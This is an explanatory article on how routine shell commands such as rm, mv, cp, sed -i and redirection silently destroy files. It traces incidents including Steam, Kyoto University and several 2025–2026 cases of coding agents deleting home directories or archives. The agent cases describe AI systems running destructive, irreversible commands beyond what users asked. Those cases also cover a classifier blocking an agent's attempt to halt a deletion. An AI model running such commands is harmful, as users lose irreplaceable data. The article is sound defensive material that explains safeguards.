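# Routine-looking commands that silently destroy data or state

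## What a command's text shows and what it leaves out

A command is a line of text that makes a computer run a program. Programmers use commands to copy files, save versions of their code, change databases and rent or release machines in a data centre. Much of this work involves deleting or overwriting something, usually harmlessly. But some everyday commands affect far more than their wording suggests, without giving any sign of it. People have long lost data this way, and language models now run the same commands on people's machines, often many in a row.

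### The parts of a command

People type commands into a terminal, a window that accepts and displays text, and a program called the shell interprets each line. Bash, from the GNU Project, is a common shell on Linux. *Simple Commands*, a section of its manual, describes the usual form of a command as a row of words separated by blanks, in which the first word names the program and the others are its arguments. In `rm notes.txt`, the program is `rm`, which removes files, and the argument is `notes.txt`. An option is an argument that changes how the program behaves, and it usually begins with a hyphen. For example, `rm -r drafts` removes the directory (folder) `drafts` and everything inside it. Adding `-f`, for "force", turns off the questions `rm` might otherwise ask, and people often write the two options together as `-rf`.

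A command also depends on things that nobody typed. Every shell has a current directory, and a file name without a leading slash refers to a file there. If the current directory is `/home/ana/work`, then `notes.txt` means `/home/ana/work/notes.txt`. The shell also holds environment variables, which are named values that it passes to the programs it starts. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the part of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems that covers shells, describes several of them, including `HOME`, the location of the user's home directory, and `PATH`, the list of directories in which the shell searches for programs. A different `PATH` can make `rm` start a different program.

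When a program ends, it returns a number called the exit status. Zero means success. The shell does not normally display this number, but scripts and other programs use it to determine which step runs next.

### One command in two directories

In `rm -rf build/*`, the asterisk is a wildcard. The shell replaces `build/*` with the names of all items in `build` except those that begin with a dot.

Ana runs `rm -rf build` in `/home/ana/website`, where `build` contains web pages that a program generates from her source files. She loses nothing of value, since she can generate the pages again in a minute. The next day she runs the same command in `/home/ana/house`, where `build` contains photographs and invoices from the building of her house. `rm` doesn't move files to a trash folder, so unless she has a backup, they are gone. Both times, the command prints nothing and returns an exit status of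 zero.

A third possibility is that the directory has no `build` at all. A POSIX shell then finds no match for `build/*` and passes that text to `rm` unchanged. Without `-f`, `rm` would report that no such file exists. With `-f`, a missing file produces no message and doesn't change the exit status, according to The Open Group's *rm* (2024), so Ana would again see an empty screen and an exit status of zero.

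The *reach* of a command is everything it alters or deletes, whether or not its text names it. *Run-time state* is the set of facts outside the text that determine the reach: the current directory, the values of variables, which files exist, which disks are attached, and whose credentials the command uses. Run-time state can be hard to see even for someone who looks. Suppose that `build` is a symbolic link, which is a pointer to another directory. The POSIX standard forbids `rm` to follow such links as it descends through a directory, but here the link is part of the path that the shell passes to `rm`, so `rm` deletes the files in the linked directory.

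A person who reads `rm -rf build/*` in a log or an approval request cannot tell from the text alone what it deletes. They would also need to know where it runs and what is there.

### Silent destruction

Silent destruction is the loss of data or state without a prompt, error or warning. The command usually returns a success status. Both of Ana's deletions were silent, though only one did harm.

It is tempting to blame `-f`, but plain `rm` is nearly as quiet. The Open Group gives the exact condition under which `rm` asks before it deletes a file:

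`(NOT f_option) AND ((not_writable AND input_is_terminal) OR i_option)`

`rm` prompts for confirmation only when the user passes `-i`, or when the file is write-protected and the input comes from a terminal. The option `-f` turns off both prompts. If `notes.txt` is an ordinary file that the user can write to, `rm notes.txt` deletes it without a prompt. When a script or another program runs the command, the input often doesn't come from a terminal, and `rm` then skips the prompt for write-protected files even without `-f`. The option `-v` makes `rm` print each file's name, but only after removing the file.

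These commands run without a confirmation prompt so that they work in unattended scripts, which would otherwise hang waiting for an answer. As a result, a person typing the same command gets no prompt either.

### Four ways in which reach exceeds appearance

Some destructive commands name exactly what they destroy. If Ana types `rm thesis.docx` when she meant `rm thesis-old.docx`, a careful reader could have caught the mistake. The harder cases are commands that affect more than their text shows. This happens in four main ways.

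The shell can widen a command's target before the program starts. It first rewrites wildcards, variables and the tilde (`~`, which stands for the home directory) into final arguments, a process called expansion. The order of these rewrites also matters, and causes some of the worst accidents with `rm`. Because `rm` receives only the resulting list of paths, it can't distinguish a pattern that happened to match 4,000 files from 4,000 names that somebody typed on purpose.

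A command can also replace existing data as a side effect of doing something else. `sort names.txt > list.txt` sorts a list of names, and the `>` sends the result to `list.txt`. Although this looks like it only creates a file, the shell empties `list.txt` if it already exists. It does this before starting the program, so a misspelling such as `srot names.txt > list.txt` leaves an empty file and an error message that mentions `srot` but not `list.txt`. Other standard programs behave similarly. Under the default rule in the general definitions of The Open Group (2024), a program that "creates" a regular file where one already exists cuts the old file to zero length and leaves its owner and permissions unchanged. The file's name and location also stay the same, so a directory listing shows the change only in the size and date.

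A command can also delete things it doesn't name, because they belong to or depend on something it does name. Most people expect this of `rm -r`, which deletes a directory along with its contents. It is less obvious in a database, where designers can link records so that deleting a customer also deletes the customer's orders and the payments attached to those orders. This automatic deletion is called a cascade. The command names only the customer, and the links that cause the other deletions are in the database's definition, which somebody else may have written years earlier.

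Some tools take a description of a desired state and change the system to match it. With the `--delete` option, `rsync` copies one directory to another and removes anything from the destination that the source lacks. Tools that manage rented servers compare a configuration file with their record of existing servers and delete those the file no longer lists. Neither the command nor the configuration names the items that will be deleted, because the tool selects them by their absence. If the source directory normally holds the contents of an external disk and the disk is unplugged, the directory is empty, and the same `rsync` command empties the destination too.

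These mechanisms can combine. A variable with the wrong value can point a mirroring tool to the wrong source, and the tool will then work as designed and delete everything in the destination that is not in that source.

### What "success" means

The GNU Project's *Exit Status*, part of the Bash manual, states that a command that returns zero has succeeded "for the shell's purposes", and that any other number up to 255 indicates some kind of failure. For example, 127 means that the shell could not find the program, and 126 means that it found a file it could not execute. The GNU Project's *Exit status*, a page in the manual for the basic Linux utilities, names 14 programs that depart from this convention in some way. One of them is `test`, which checks a condition and returns 1 when it is false, although nothing has gone wrong.

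An exit status of zero from `rm` means that it deleted every entry specified by its arguments after expansion, regardless of what Ana intended. It performed the same operation and returned the same status in the website folder and the house folder, with no access to any fact that would have distinguished the two cases.

A command that returns a failure status may still have destroyed data. When `rm` cannot delete a file, it prints an error and goes on to the next. If it fails on one file out of 4,000, it returns a failure status even though it has deleted the other 3,999.

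The status becomes more misleading when people join commands together. Take this line, which is meant to archive a folder of photographs and then delete the original:

`tar -cf - photos | gzip > photos.tar.gz && rm -r photos`

The program `tar` bundles the photographs, the vertical bar passes the bundle to `gzip` for compression, and `&&` starts `rm` only if the part before it returned zero. This check can miss a failure in `tar`, because a chain of programs joined by vertical bars normally returns only the exit status of its last member, as The Open Group specifies. If `tar` stops halfway because of a disk error, `gzip` compresses whatever it received and returns zero. `rm` then deletes the only complete copy. `tar` will have printed an error, but nobody may be there to read it. A shell setting called `pipefail` makes the chain return a failure if any member fails, but the user has to turn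 it on. Failures are even harder to detect in commands that run in the background, because the shell records a zero for them as soon as it starts them, and a script has to check separately how they ended.

### Commands from a coding agent

A coding agent completes programming tasks by reading files and running commands on a computer. It consists of a language model, which only produces text, and an ordinary program around it, often called the harness, which runs the commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request along with instructions and some facts about the machine. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the conversation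 and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message.

A command's text does not fully specify the state in which it runs. In the tool definition that Bolin reproduces, the command and its working directory are separate fields, and only the command is required. Systems also differ in what carries over between commands. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, its documentation for developers building their own agents on Claude models, describes a single shell that stays open, so the current directory and environment variables persist. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, starts a new process for each command. According to Anthropic's tools reference page, a change of directory in Claude Code normally persists as long as it stays within the project, but environment variables do not persist. In a subagent, a separate session to which the main one delegates part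 of a task, directory changes do not persist either.

Suppose a model runs `cd build` to change the current directory to `build`, then runs `rm -rf *` as a separate command. In the main session, this empties `build`. In a subagent, the second command runs in the directory where the subagent started, which may well be the top of the project, and deletes the source code there. The text of the commands is the same in both cases, and the output would not help the model notice the difference because a successful `rm` prints nothing.

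A person may not see any of this until much later. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user message led to an average of about 10 actions, and sometimes more than 100, including reading files, editing them and running commands. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, which include which commands to run. Both percentages are estimates based on a model's reading of the transcripts. The study excludes non-interactive use, which people presumably supervise even less.

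How often an agent asks for permission before acting depends on its settings. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode, in which the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command, and an automatic mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) reviews most actions instead of the user. In recent versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in automatic mode by default. Some people had stopped checking each action before that became the default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an Anthropic study from early 2026, says new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions.

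The user does reliably see the message at the end of the turn. The model writes that message from the conversation so far, where a deletion that silently went wrong looks the same as a successful one.

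## How shell expansion widens what rm deletes

Before the shell starts a program, it rewrites the command in a fixed order. The POSIX standard gives four stages:

1. The shell replaces a tilde at the start of a word with a home directory, and each variable with its value. It also performs command substitution: it runs any command written inside `$(...)` and puts that command's output in its place.
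2. It cuts the results of variables and command substitutions into separate words wherever they contain a space, a tab or a line break. This is word splitting.
3. It replaces wildcard patterns with the names of matching files.
4. It removes the quotation marks that the user typed.

Bash follows the same order, after a stage of its own that turns `{jan,feb}` into two words.

Quotation marks determine which stages apply. Inside double quotes, the shell still replaces variables and runs command substitutions, but it doesn't expand tildes or wildcards or split words. Inside single quotes, it changes nothing. Many programmers shorten this to "always quote your variables", a sound rule that prevents only some of the accidents below.

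### Three commands traced to their final arguments

Suppose that Ana has a folder called `old photos`, and a script is meant to delete it:

```
dir="/home/ana/old photos"
rm -rf $dir
```

The first stage turns `$dir` into `/home/ana/old photos`, and the second splits it at the space, so `rm` receives two arguments, `/home/ana/old` and `photos`. It deletes each one if it exists, looking for `photos` in the script's current directory, and leaves `/home/ana/old photos` untouched. If neither exists, `-f` suppresses the error messages. The damage depends on where the space falls. If somebody had typed the value as `/home/ana /old`, with a stray space, the first argument would be Ana's entire home directory.

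Double quotes, as in `rm -rf "$dir"`, prevent the splitting, so `rm` receives one argument with the space intact. Zsh, the default shell on Macs, does not split unquoted variables, so a script can pass every test on a Mac and then misbehave under Bash on a server.

The second command empties a directory but keeps the directory itself:

`rm -rf "$dir"/*`

This time `dir` has no value, perhaps because an earlier step failed. The first stage leaves `""/*`, and the second stage has nothing to split. At the third stage the empty quotes add no characters, so the pattern is `/*`. The shell replaces it with `/bin`, `/boot`, `/etc`, `/home` and everything else at the top of the file system. `rm` receives these as ordinary paths and starts deleting them.

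The quotes in `rm -rf "$dir"/*` are correctly placed and keep the variable's value in one piece, but they don't help if the variable is empty. With an empty value, `rm -rf "$dir"` passes `rm` an empty name and deletes nothing. Adding `/*` after the variable makes the shell expand the argument to the contents of the root directory, which `rm` then tries to delete.

The third command involves a directory whose name is a single tilde. The name is legal, but such directories usually appear by accident. If a program runs `mkdir "~"`, the quotes stop the shell from expanding the tilde, so `mkdir` creates a folder called `~` in the current directory. Someone who notices the folder may type `rm -rf ~` to remove it. The shell expands the unquoted tilde, so `rm` receives `/home/ana`. The folder called `~` survives unless it is inside the home directory. Running `rm -rf "~"` would have removed the right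 folder, and so would `rm -rf ./~`, because the tilde no longer starts the word.

Claude Code has made this mistake, according to a collection of such incidents from Docker, which sells software for isolating coding agents. Issue 12637 on Claude Code's public tracker, dated 28 November 2025, says the agent created a directory named `~` and later tried to remove it with an unquoted `rm -rf ~`.

### Two losses that predate coding agents

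The empty variable has a well-known precedent. In January 2015 a user reported on Valve's public bug tracker that Steam, the company's game store, had deleted every file the user owned on a Linux machine, including those on an external backup drive. The user had just moved Steam's folder. Steam's start-up script worked out its own location with this line:

`STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"`

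The inner part removes the file name from the script's path, changes to the remaining directory and prints its full path. If the change of directory fails, `echo` never runs and the substitution leaves `STEAMROOT` empty. A later part of the script, meant to reset a broken installation, ran `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, just below a programmer's comment that read "Scary!" When `STEAMROOT` is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, as in Ana's second example.

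In December 2021, Kyoto University lost about 77 terabytes of research data from its supercomputer. The loss included some 34 million files belonging to 14 research groups, and the university said it could not restore the data of four of those groups from backup. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied and maintained the system, accepted full responsibility and explained the cause in a report to the university. A backup script used `find`, a program that searches directories, to delete old log files. An engineer improved the script, renamed some variables to make it easier to read, and copied the new version over the old one while the old one was running. Bash reads a script from disk piece by piece as it runs, so it ran the beginning of the old version and the end of the new one. The end referred to variables that the old beginning had never set, so `find` deleted files from the main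 storage area instead of the log directory.

Each version of that script would have passed a careful review, because the fault was in the combination of versions, which existed only in the memory of one running shell.

### `~/` at the end of a list

The best-known case with a coding agent is simpler. On 8 December 2025 a Reddit user described asking Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository (a project folder with its saved history) and losing most of a Mac. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the command:

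`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The shell expands the tilde, so `rm` receives three project folders followed by the user's home directory, even though the command contains no variable or wildcard. The tilde caused the loss, since `rm -rf ~` would have deleted the same files without the "single trailing slash" that Docker blames.

The wording of the command comes from a reply in which Claude read the log and identified the line responsible. The user pasted that reply into the original post, which Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* reproduces. The reply is weaker evidence than the log itself, but the losses Claude listed are consistent with the command. They included the desktop, documents, stored passwords and Claude Code's login details, which macOS keeps in the home directory.

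Nobody has established why the agent added `~/`. Docker suggests that the model may have taken "clean up" to include the home directory, or copied a pattern from its training data. Issue 12637, from ten days earlier, points to another possibility. If the repository contained a folder named `~`, a directory listing that marks folders with a slash would have shown `~/` next to `tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/`. Copying those names into a command would have produced this line. This is a guess that the user's post neither supports nor rules out.

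This command is unusual among the agent cases because its text shows what it would delete. Someone who read the whole line and knew that a tilde means the home directory could have stopped it.

On 21 October 2025, developer Mike Wolak filed an earlier report, issue 10077. According to Docker, Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the root of a Linux system and deleted every file that his account owned. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`. Docker does not give the full command, but the standard `rm` on Linux refuses to delete `/` itself and stops with a warning. Errors for one top-level directory after another suggest that `rm` received those directories as separate arguments, which happens when the shell expands `/*`. An empty variable is a likely source of the `/*`, though not the only possible one.

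Wolak had left Claude Code's permission prompts on. According to Docker, before he approved the command, the permission system did not detect how it would expand. An approval prompt also shows only the unexpanded text.

### The Mythic Society's archive

On 19 July 2026 Claude Code destroyed part of the archive of the Mythic Society, a learned society in Bengaluru, India, that has documented old stone inscriptions, temples and coins since 2021. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a security blog's account based on issue 82165 on Claude Code's tracker, puts the loss at roughly 15% of the records. Some were the only photographs of their sites. Udaya Kumar P L, who directs the project, had asked the agent to clear an application's cache, the temporary files that it keeps to save time. The agent used `find` to look for directories with "ache" in their names, such as `cache`, directly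 inside one temporary folder. For each match, `find` was to run the line below, with `sudo -u www-data` in front of it to choose the account:

`sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null" _ {}`

Here `sh -c` starts a second shell, which runs a piece of text as a command. Each argument after that text becomes a numbered variable inside the second shell. The underscore becomes `$0`, and the path that `find` puts in place of `{}` becomes `$1`. The second shell should then have run `rm -rf "$1"/*` on the cache directory.

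But two shells process this line, and the first one gets to `$1` before the second one exists. The text after `sh -c` is inside double quotes, where variables still expand. The first shell had no `$1` of its own, so it put nothing there. It also turned each `\"` into a plain quotation mark. The second shell received this:

`rm -rf ""/* 2>/dev/null`

`find` still passed the correct path as `$1`, but the text no longer used it. One matching directory was enough to start deleting from the root of the file system.

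Putting the inner command in single quotes, as in `sh -c 'rm -rf "$1"/*' _ {}`, fixes the problem by leaving `$1` for the second shell to expand. The faulty version is hard to spot because it looks careful, limiting the search to one folder and quoting the variable. Anyone checking the line has to work out which of the two shells will expand each variable.

The ending `2>/dev/null` throws away error messages. Wolak's log had thousands of them, and here there were none to see.

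Udaya was using Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine on a Windows computer and makes the Windows drives available under `/mnt`. Since `/*` includes `/mnt`, the deletion spread to the `C:` and `D:` drives.

The CyberSec Guru wrongly attributes this to elevated privileges, which it says the command gained from `sudo -u www-data` and from "root escalations" as `rm` worked through the system. `sudo` can run a program as any user, and `-u www-data` selects the restricted account that web servers use. `rm` does not gain privileges by walking through directories. It didn't need them for the Windows drives, because by default the Linux subsystem gives every Linux account the same access to those drives as the Windows user who started it.

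The same point also casts doubt on the article's claim that the command wiped the Linux system and its live databases. `www-data` could delete the website's own files, but a database server normally keeps its files under a separate account and denies other accounts access. The databases should therefore have survived, unless someone had set them up differently or stored them on a Windows drive.

According to The CyberSec Guru, the agent detected that files were disappearing and tried to stop the process, then to shut down the Linux subsystem. Claude Code's safety classifier blocked both attempts as interference with running work. The deletion lasted about four minutes, until Udaya shut the subsystem down by hand. Recovery programs could still list the file names, but the contents came back as zeros. Modern solid-state drives have a feature called TRIM, which erases the space deleted files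 occupied soon after the system reports it as free, so the contents often can't be recovered.

### Codex and the `HOME` variable

In the same month, Codex users reported losses with a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6. The investor Matt Shumer said it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his production database, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. On 16 July, Willison (2026) reposted an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team and wrote that OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports". He said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access to the machine without a sandbox (which limits what its commands can touch) or auto review (which is supposed to reject high-risk actions). The model tried to override the `HOME` variable to set up a temporary directory, and then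 deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that OpenAI called such cases extremely rare. The explanation fits Shumer's loss much better than Lemos's, because a production database normally runs on a server and deleting a home directory would not remove it. A script or saved password in that directory might still have played some part. Sottiaux wrote "most commonly", which allows for other causes.

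Many programs keep their settings and caches in the home directory, which they find through the `HOME` variable. Pointing `HOME` at an empty folder is therefore a quick way to run a test without the user's own settings affecting it. Somebody has to delete the folder afterwards.

None of the published accounts includes the command, so the mechanism has to be reconstructed. The shell's rules allow at least three explanations for how `$HOME` could still refer to the real home directory after the model had changed the variable.

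The model may have made the change for one command only:

```
HOME=/tmp/run7 ./run-tests.sh
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

An assignment written in front of a command applies only to that command. Suppose a script's first line puts `HOME=/tmp/run7` in front of the test command, and its second line runs `rm` on the contents of `$HOME`. The tests would use `/tmp/run7`, but on the second line the shell would expand `$HOME` to its old value, and `rm` would delete the user's files.

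The command `HOME=/tmp/run7 rm -rf "$HOME"` would delete the old home directory, even though it sets `HOME` on the same line. The shell expands `"$HOME"` before it applies the assignment, so `rm` receives the old path as its argument and the new value only in its environment.

The third possibility comes from how an agent runs commands. Suppose the model runs `export HOME=/tmp/run7`, which changes the variable until that shell exits, and sends `rm -rf "$HOME"` in a later tool call. If the harness starts a new shell for each call, as Claude Code does, `HOME` has its original value again and `rm` targets the real home directory. In a single terminal window, the same two commands would delete only `/tmp/run7`, and a model trained on examples of people typing into terminals might well write them as if they shared a shell.

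Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* instead says the model "accidentally clears" the variable. If the model had emptied `HOME`, `rm -rf "$HOME"` would have deleted nothing. The home directory would have been at risk only if more text followed the variable, as in `"$HOME"/*`, and the rest of the machine would then have been at risk too. Sottiaux's wording, that the model deleted `$HOME`, suggests the variable still had its original value.

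By August OpenAI had made several changes. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a short news digest, says that OpenAI instructed Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, tightened automatic checks on risky deletions, and added training against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarises The Decoder, says that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. Both reports are second-hand, and neither explains how the verification works.

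A developer named Sebastien Guillemot ran into a close relative of this problem in August 2026, described in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. He had asked Claude for a script that would give each of his agents its own temporary folder and delete the folder afterwards. Claude tested whether the script would refuse dangerous targets, including his home directory. The script correctly identified them as dangerous. Then the test cleaned up after itself, using a variable with the same name as the one it had used for the dangerous targets. A simplified version, which is not the actual script, would be:

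```
target="/tmp/agent-42"     # a folder made for the test
target="$HOME"             # a target the script should refuse
rm -rf "$target"           # clean-up at the end of the test
```

Guillemot interrupted the deletion too late, but he later reconstructed most of the data from saved code and session logs. Claude Code's safety rules had triggered a switch to a weaker model partway through the job, and this probably contributed, according to Tom's Hardware. The only evidence it gives is the stronger model's better record at coding.

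### Safeguards in the shell and in rm

If a variable is written as `${dir:?}`, the shell reports an error and does not run the command when the variable is unset or empty. `rm -rf "${dir:?}"/*` therefore either deletes the contents of the directory named in `dir` or deletes nothing. Without the colon, `${dir?}` catches only unset variables, so the command still runs when the variable is empty.

The setting `set -u` applies a similar check to every variable in a script, but it too allows variables that are set but empty. It would have missed the Steam bug, because the failed command substitution set `STEAMROOT` to an empty string. It also applies only to the shell in which it is turned on, so an agent whose harness starts a new shell for every call would have to turn it on each time.

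The table shows what each measure would have done in the cases where a variable was at fault. The Codex entry assumes that the reconstruction above is correct.

| Loss | The variable at run time | Double quotes | `set -u` | `${var:?}` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, 2015 | set but empty | no help | no help | stops it |
| Kyoto University, 2021 | not set | no help | stops it | stops it |
| Mythic Society, 2026 | not set in the first shell | no help | stops it | stops it |
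| Codex and `HOME`, 2026 | set to the real home directory | no help | no help | no help |
| Guillemot, 2026 | set to the real home directory | no help | no help | no help |

In the Mythic Society's case, even a misplaced `${1:?}` would have prevented the deletion. The first shell would still have expanded it too early, but it would have found no value and stopped with an error before `find` started.

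The last two rows need a different approach, since the variable has a perfectly valid value that happens to be the wrong one. Choosing a new name for the temporary directory would help a good deal:

```
scratch="$(mktemp -d)"
HOME="${scratch:?}" ./run-tests.sh
rm -rf -- "${scratch:?}"
```

`mktemp -d` creates an empty directory with a unique name and prints its path. If the harness runs the last line in a new shell, `scratch` has no value there and `${scratch:?}` stops the deletion. `HOME` is a bad choice for this job because it points to the user's files again if a change to it is lost. A script can also check the value itself, for example by deleting only paths inside `/tmp`, but it has to resolve symbolic links and `..` first because a path that begins with `/tmp` can still lead elsewhere.

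The `--` in the last line marks the end of the options, which matters mostly with wildcards. If a directory contains a file called `-rf`, the shell includes that name when it expands the `*` in `rm *`, and `rm` on Linux reads it as an option and deletes subdirectories too. With `rm -- *`, `rm` treats every name as a file. The `--` doesn't prevent any of the other losses described here.

ShellCheck, a free program that checks shell scripts for likely mistakes, has a warning for the Steam bug. Warning SC2115 appears when a script passes `rm` a variable followed by a slash. It recommends `${var:?}`, and its documentation uses Steam's own line as the example. Another warning, SC2086, covers unquoted variables. Like any checker that reads unexpanded text, ShellCheck can't detect that a variable will contain the home directory. It also treats the text after `sh -c` as only a string. It would have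 found nothing wrong at Kyoto, either, unless somebody had run it on the accidental mixture of two versions. Agents also tend to write commands and run them immediately, which leaves no script to check.

On most Linux systems, `--preserve-root` is on by default and makes `rm` refuse to delete `/` recursively. This stops `rm -rf /` but not `rm -rf /*`, because the shell expands the pattern before `rm` runs, so `rm` never receives `/` as an argument. Every empty-variable command in this section that ran `rm` ended in `/*`. A less familiar option, `--one-file-system`, has to be added to the command explicitly. It makes `rm` skip any directory on a different file system from the argument that led to it. With this option, the Mythic Society's command would have skipped the Windows drives, which were separate file systems under `/mnt`, but it would still have deleted whatever `www-data` could delete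 on the Linux side.

All these measures depend on whoever writes the command, but the operating system enforces a sandbox whatever the command expands to. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a standard profile in which commands can write inside the project folder but the `.git` directory, which holds the project's saved history, is read-only. Under that profile, `rm -rf "$HOME"` would fail on everything outside the project. Docker goes further and runs the agent in a small virtual machine that contains no home directory but its own. Docker says that a command like the one from December 2025 would still wipe the workspace, but considers this acceptable because the user can restore the workspace from the source repository, though this recovers only work already saved there.

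## How moving, copying, redirecting and editing overwrite files

If `thesis.txt` already exists, `mv draft.txt thesis.txt` destroys the existing file. This is easier to miss than a deletion with `rm` because the command looks like a harmless renaming.

### What happens to the old file

On Linux and macOS, a file's name is stored separately from its contents. The name is a directory entry that points to a numbered record called an inode, which holds the file's owner, permissions and the location of its contents. Several names can point to the same inode, and the system frees the contents once no name points to the inode and no program has the file open.

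Within one file system, `mv draft.txt thesis.txt` makes `thesis.txt` point to the draft's inode and removes the name `draft.txt`. The old thesis is lost unless it has another hard link. If `thesis.txt` is on a USB stick and `draft.txt` is not, GNU `mv`, the version on most Linux systems, deletes the old thesis, copies the draft to the stick and then deletes the original draft. If the stick fills up during the copy, the original draft survives but the old thesis is already gone.

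`cp draft.txt thesis.txt` keeps the old inode. It empties the existing file and writes the draft's contents into it, which changes what every other name for that file shows. Suppose Ana had made what she thought was a backup with `ln thesis.txt thesis-backup.txt`, which only gives the file a second name. After `cp`, the backup would contain the draft, whereas after `mv` it would still contain the old thesis. `cp` also follows symbolic links. If `settings.conf` is a link to a file that several programs share, `cp new.conf settings.conf` overwrites the shared file, while `mv` would replace only the link.

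A command can overwrite a file without spelling out its name. `mv report.txt archive/` replaces `archive/report.txt` if that file exists. A bug report on a GNU mailing list, *cp and mv with single wild card argument acts as if multiple* (2010), describes what happens when a user types `cp /path/*` and forgets the destination. The shell expands the wildcard, and `cp` takes the last match as the destination. In a directory that contains only `feb.csv` and `jan.csv`, `cp *` therefore overwrites January's figures with February's and returns zero. Like `rm`, `cp` and `mv` receive only the expanded names, although the report describes the behavior as a suspected logical fault in the two commands.

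### Redirecting a file into itself

`sort names.txt > names.txt` destroys the list it was meant to sort:

1. The shell opens `names.txt` for writing and cuts it to zero length.
2. It starts `sort` with the output connected to that file.
3. `sort` reads `names.txt`, finds nothing in it, writes nothing and returns zero.

`cat names.txt | sort > names.txt` is less predictable. The shell starts both sides of the vertical bar at about the same time, so `cat` may read a short file before the shell empties it. The command can therefore work in a test and destroy the file on a later run.

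`sort -o names.txt names.txt` is safe, because `sort` reads all its input before it opens the output file. For programs without such an option, the usual method is to write to a temporary file and then rename it:

`sort names.txt > names.tmp && mv names.tmp names.txt`

The `&&` makes `mv` run only if `sort` succeeds. With a semicolon, `mv` would run even if `sort` had failed, and it would replace the list with an empty or incomplete file.

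`sed` edits text line by line, and the `-i` option makes it change the file instead of printing the result. GNU `sed` writes the edited text to a new file in the same directory, then gives that file the old name. This requires write permission on the directory but not on the file, so `sed -i` can change a read-only file. It also returns zero whether it changed every line or none. A common accident is adding `-i` to a command meant for viewing. `sed -n '/TODO/p' notes.txt` prints the lines that contain "TODO", but `sed -n -i '/TODO/p' notes.txt` deletes all the other lines from the file.

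### Prompts and the options that prevent overwriting

| Command, when `b` already exists | When it asks before overwriting |
|---|---|
| `mv a b` | with `-i`, or if `b` is write-protected and the input comes from a terminal |
| `cp a b` | only with `-i` |
| `program > b` | never |
| `sed -i … b` | never |
| `move a b` on Windows | by default when a person types it, but not in a batch script |

According to Microsoft's documentation, the `/y` option stops the Windows `move` command from prompting before it overwrites a file. Setting the environment variable `COPYCMD` to `/y` has the same effect, so a plain `move a b` then overwrites `b` without a prompt.

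With `-n`, `mv` and `cp` leave existing files alone. But most versions of the GNU programs return zero after skipping a file (releases 9.2 to 9.4 returned a failure), which makes this line dangerous:

`cp -n photo.jpg backup/ && rm photo.jpg`

If `backup` already contains a different picture called `photo.jpg`, `cp -n` skips the copy and reports success, and `rm` then deletes the only copy of the new picture. Without `-n`, `cp` would have overwritten the old picture instead.

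The `-i` option needs someone to answer its prompt. If standard input has ended, as it often has when a program runs the command, GNU `mv` treats the missing answer as a no and skips the file. If standard input is open but nobody is typing, the command hangs.

Many people make `-i` permanent with an alias that turns `mv` into `mv -i`, but a later `-f` on the same line cancels it. Bash also ignores aliases in scripts and other non-interactive shells unless a setting enables them, so an agent's commands may bypass the alias. A reply in *Cursor delete files*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, says that on Windows Cursor's agent runs commands through `cmd.exe` or PowerShell, where Bash aliases have no effect.

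Bash's `noclobber` setting makes `>` fail if the target is an existing regular file. It would have saved Ana's list of names. It doesn't apply to `mv`, `cp`, `sed -i` or `sort -o`, and writing `>|` instead of `>` overrides it. Like `set -u`, it lasts only for the shell session in which it was turned on.

### Three files moved to a folder that does not exist

Ana wants to put three files into a folder called `archive`, which she believes is next to the current one:

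```
mv jan.txt ../archive
mv feb.txt ../archive
mv mar.txt ../archive
```

No folder named `archive` exists. According to tldr's *mv*, a short guide to the command, `mv` renames the source when given one source and a target that is not an existing directory. The first line therefore turns January's notes into a file named `archive`. The second replaces that file with February's notes, and the third replaces it with March's. All three commands return zero and print nothing, even though Ana has lost her January and February notes.

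The options have quite different effects on this example:

| Form of each command | Result after all three | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| `mv -n jan.txt ../archive` | January is in a file called `archive`; the others have not moved | nothing |
| `mv -b jan.txt ../archive` | March is in `archive`, February in `archive~` | January |
| `mv --backup=numbered jan.txt ../archive` | all three survive under odd names | nothing |
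| `mv -T jan.txt ../archive` | March is in `archive` | January and February |
| `mv -t ../archive jan.txt` | an error each time; nothing moves | nothing |
| `mv jan.txt ../archive/` | an error each time; nothing moves | nothing |

The `-b` option renames the existing target by adding a tilde, but it keeps only one such backup, so the third command overwrites the backup that the second one made. The `-T` option prevents the opposite mistake, moving a file into a directory when the user meant to rename it, but it doesn't protect an existing file. Ana's best options are `-t`, which requires an existing directory, or a slash at the end of the target. On Macs, `mv` lacks `-b`, `-T` and `-t`, but the slash still works.

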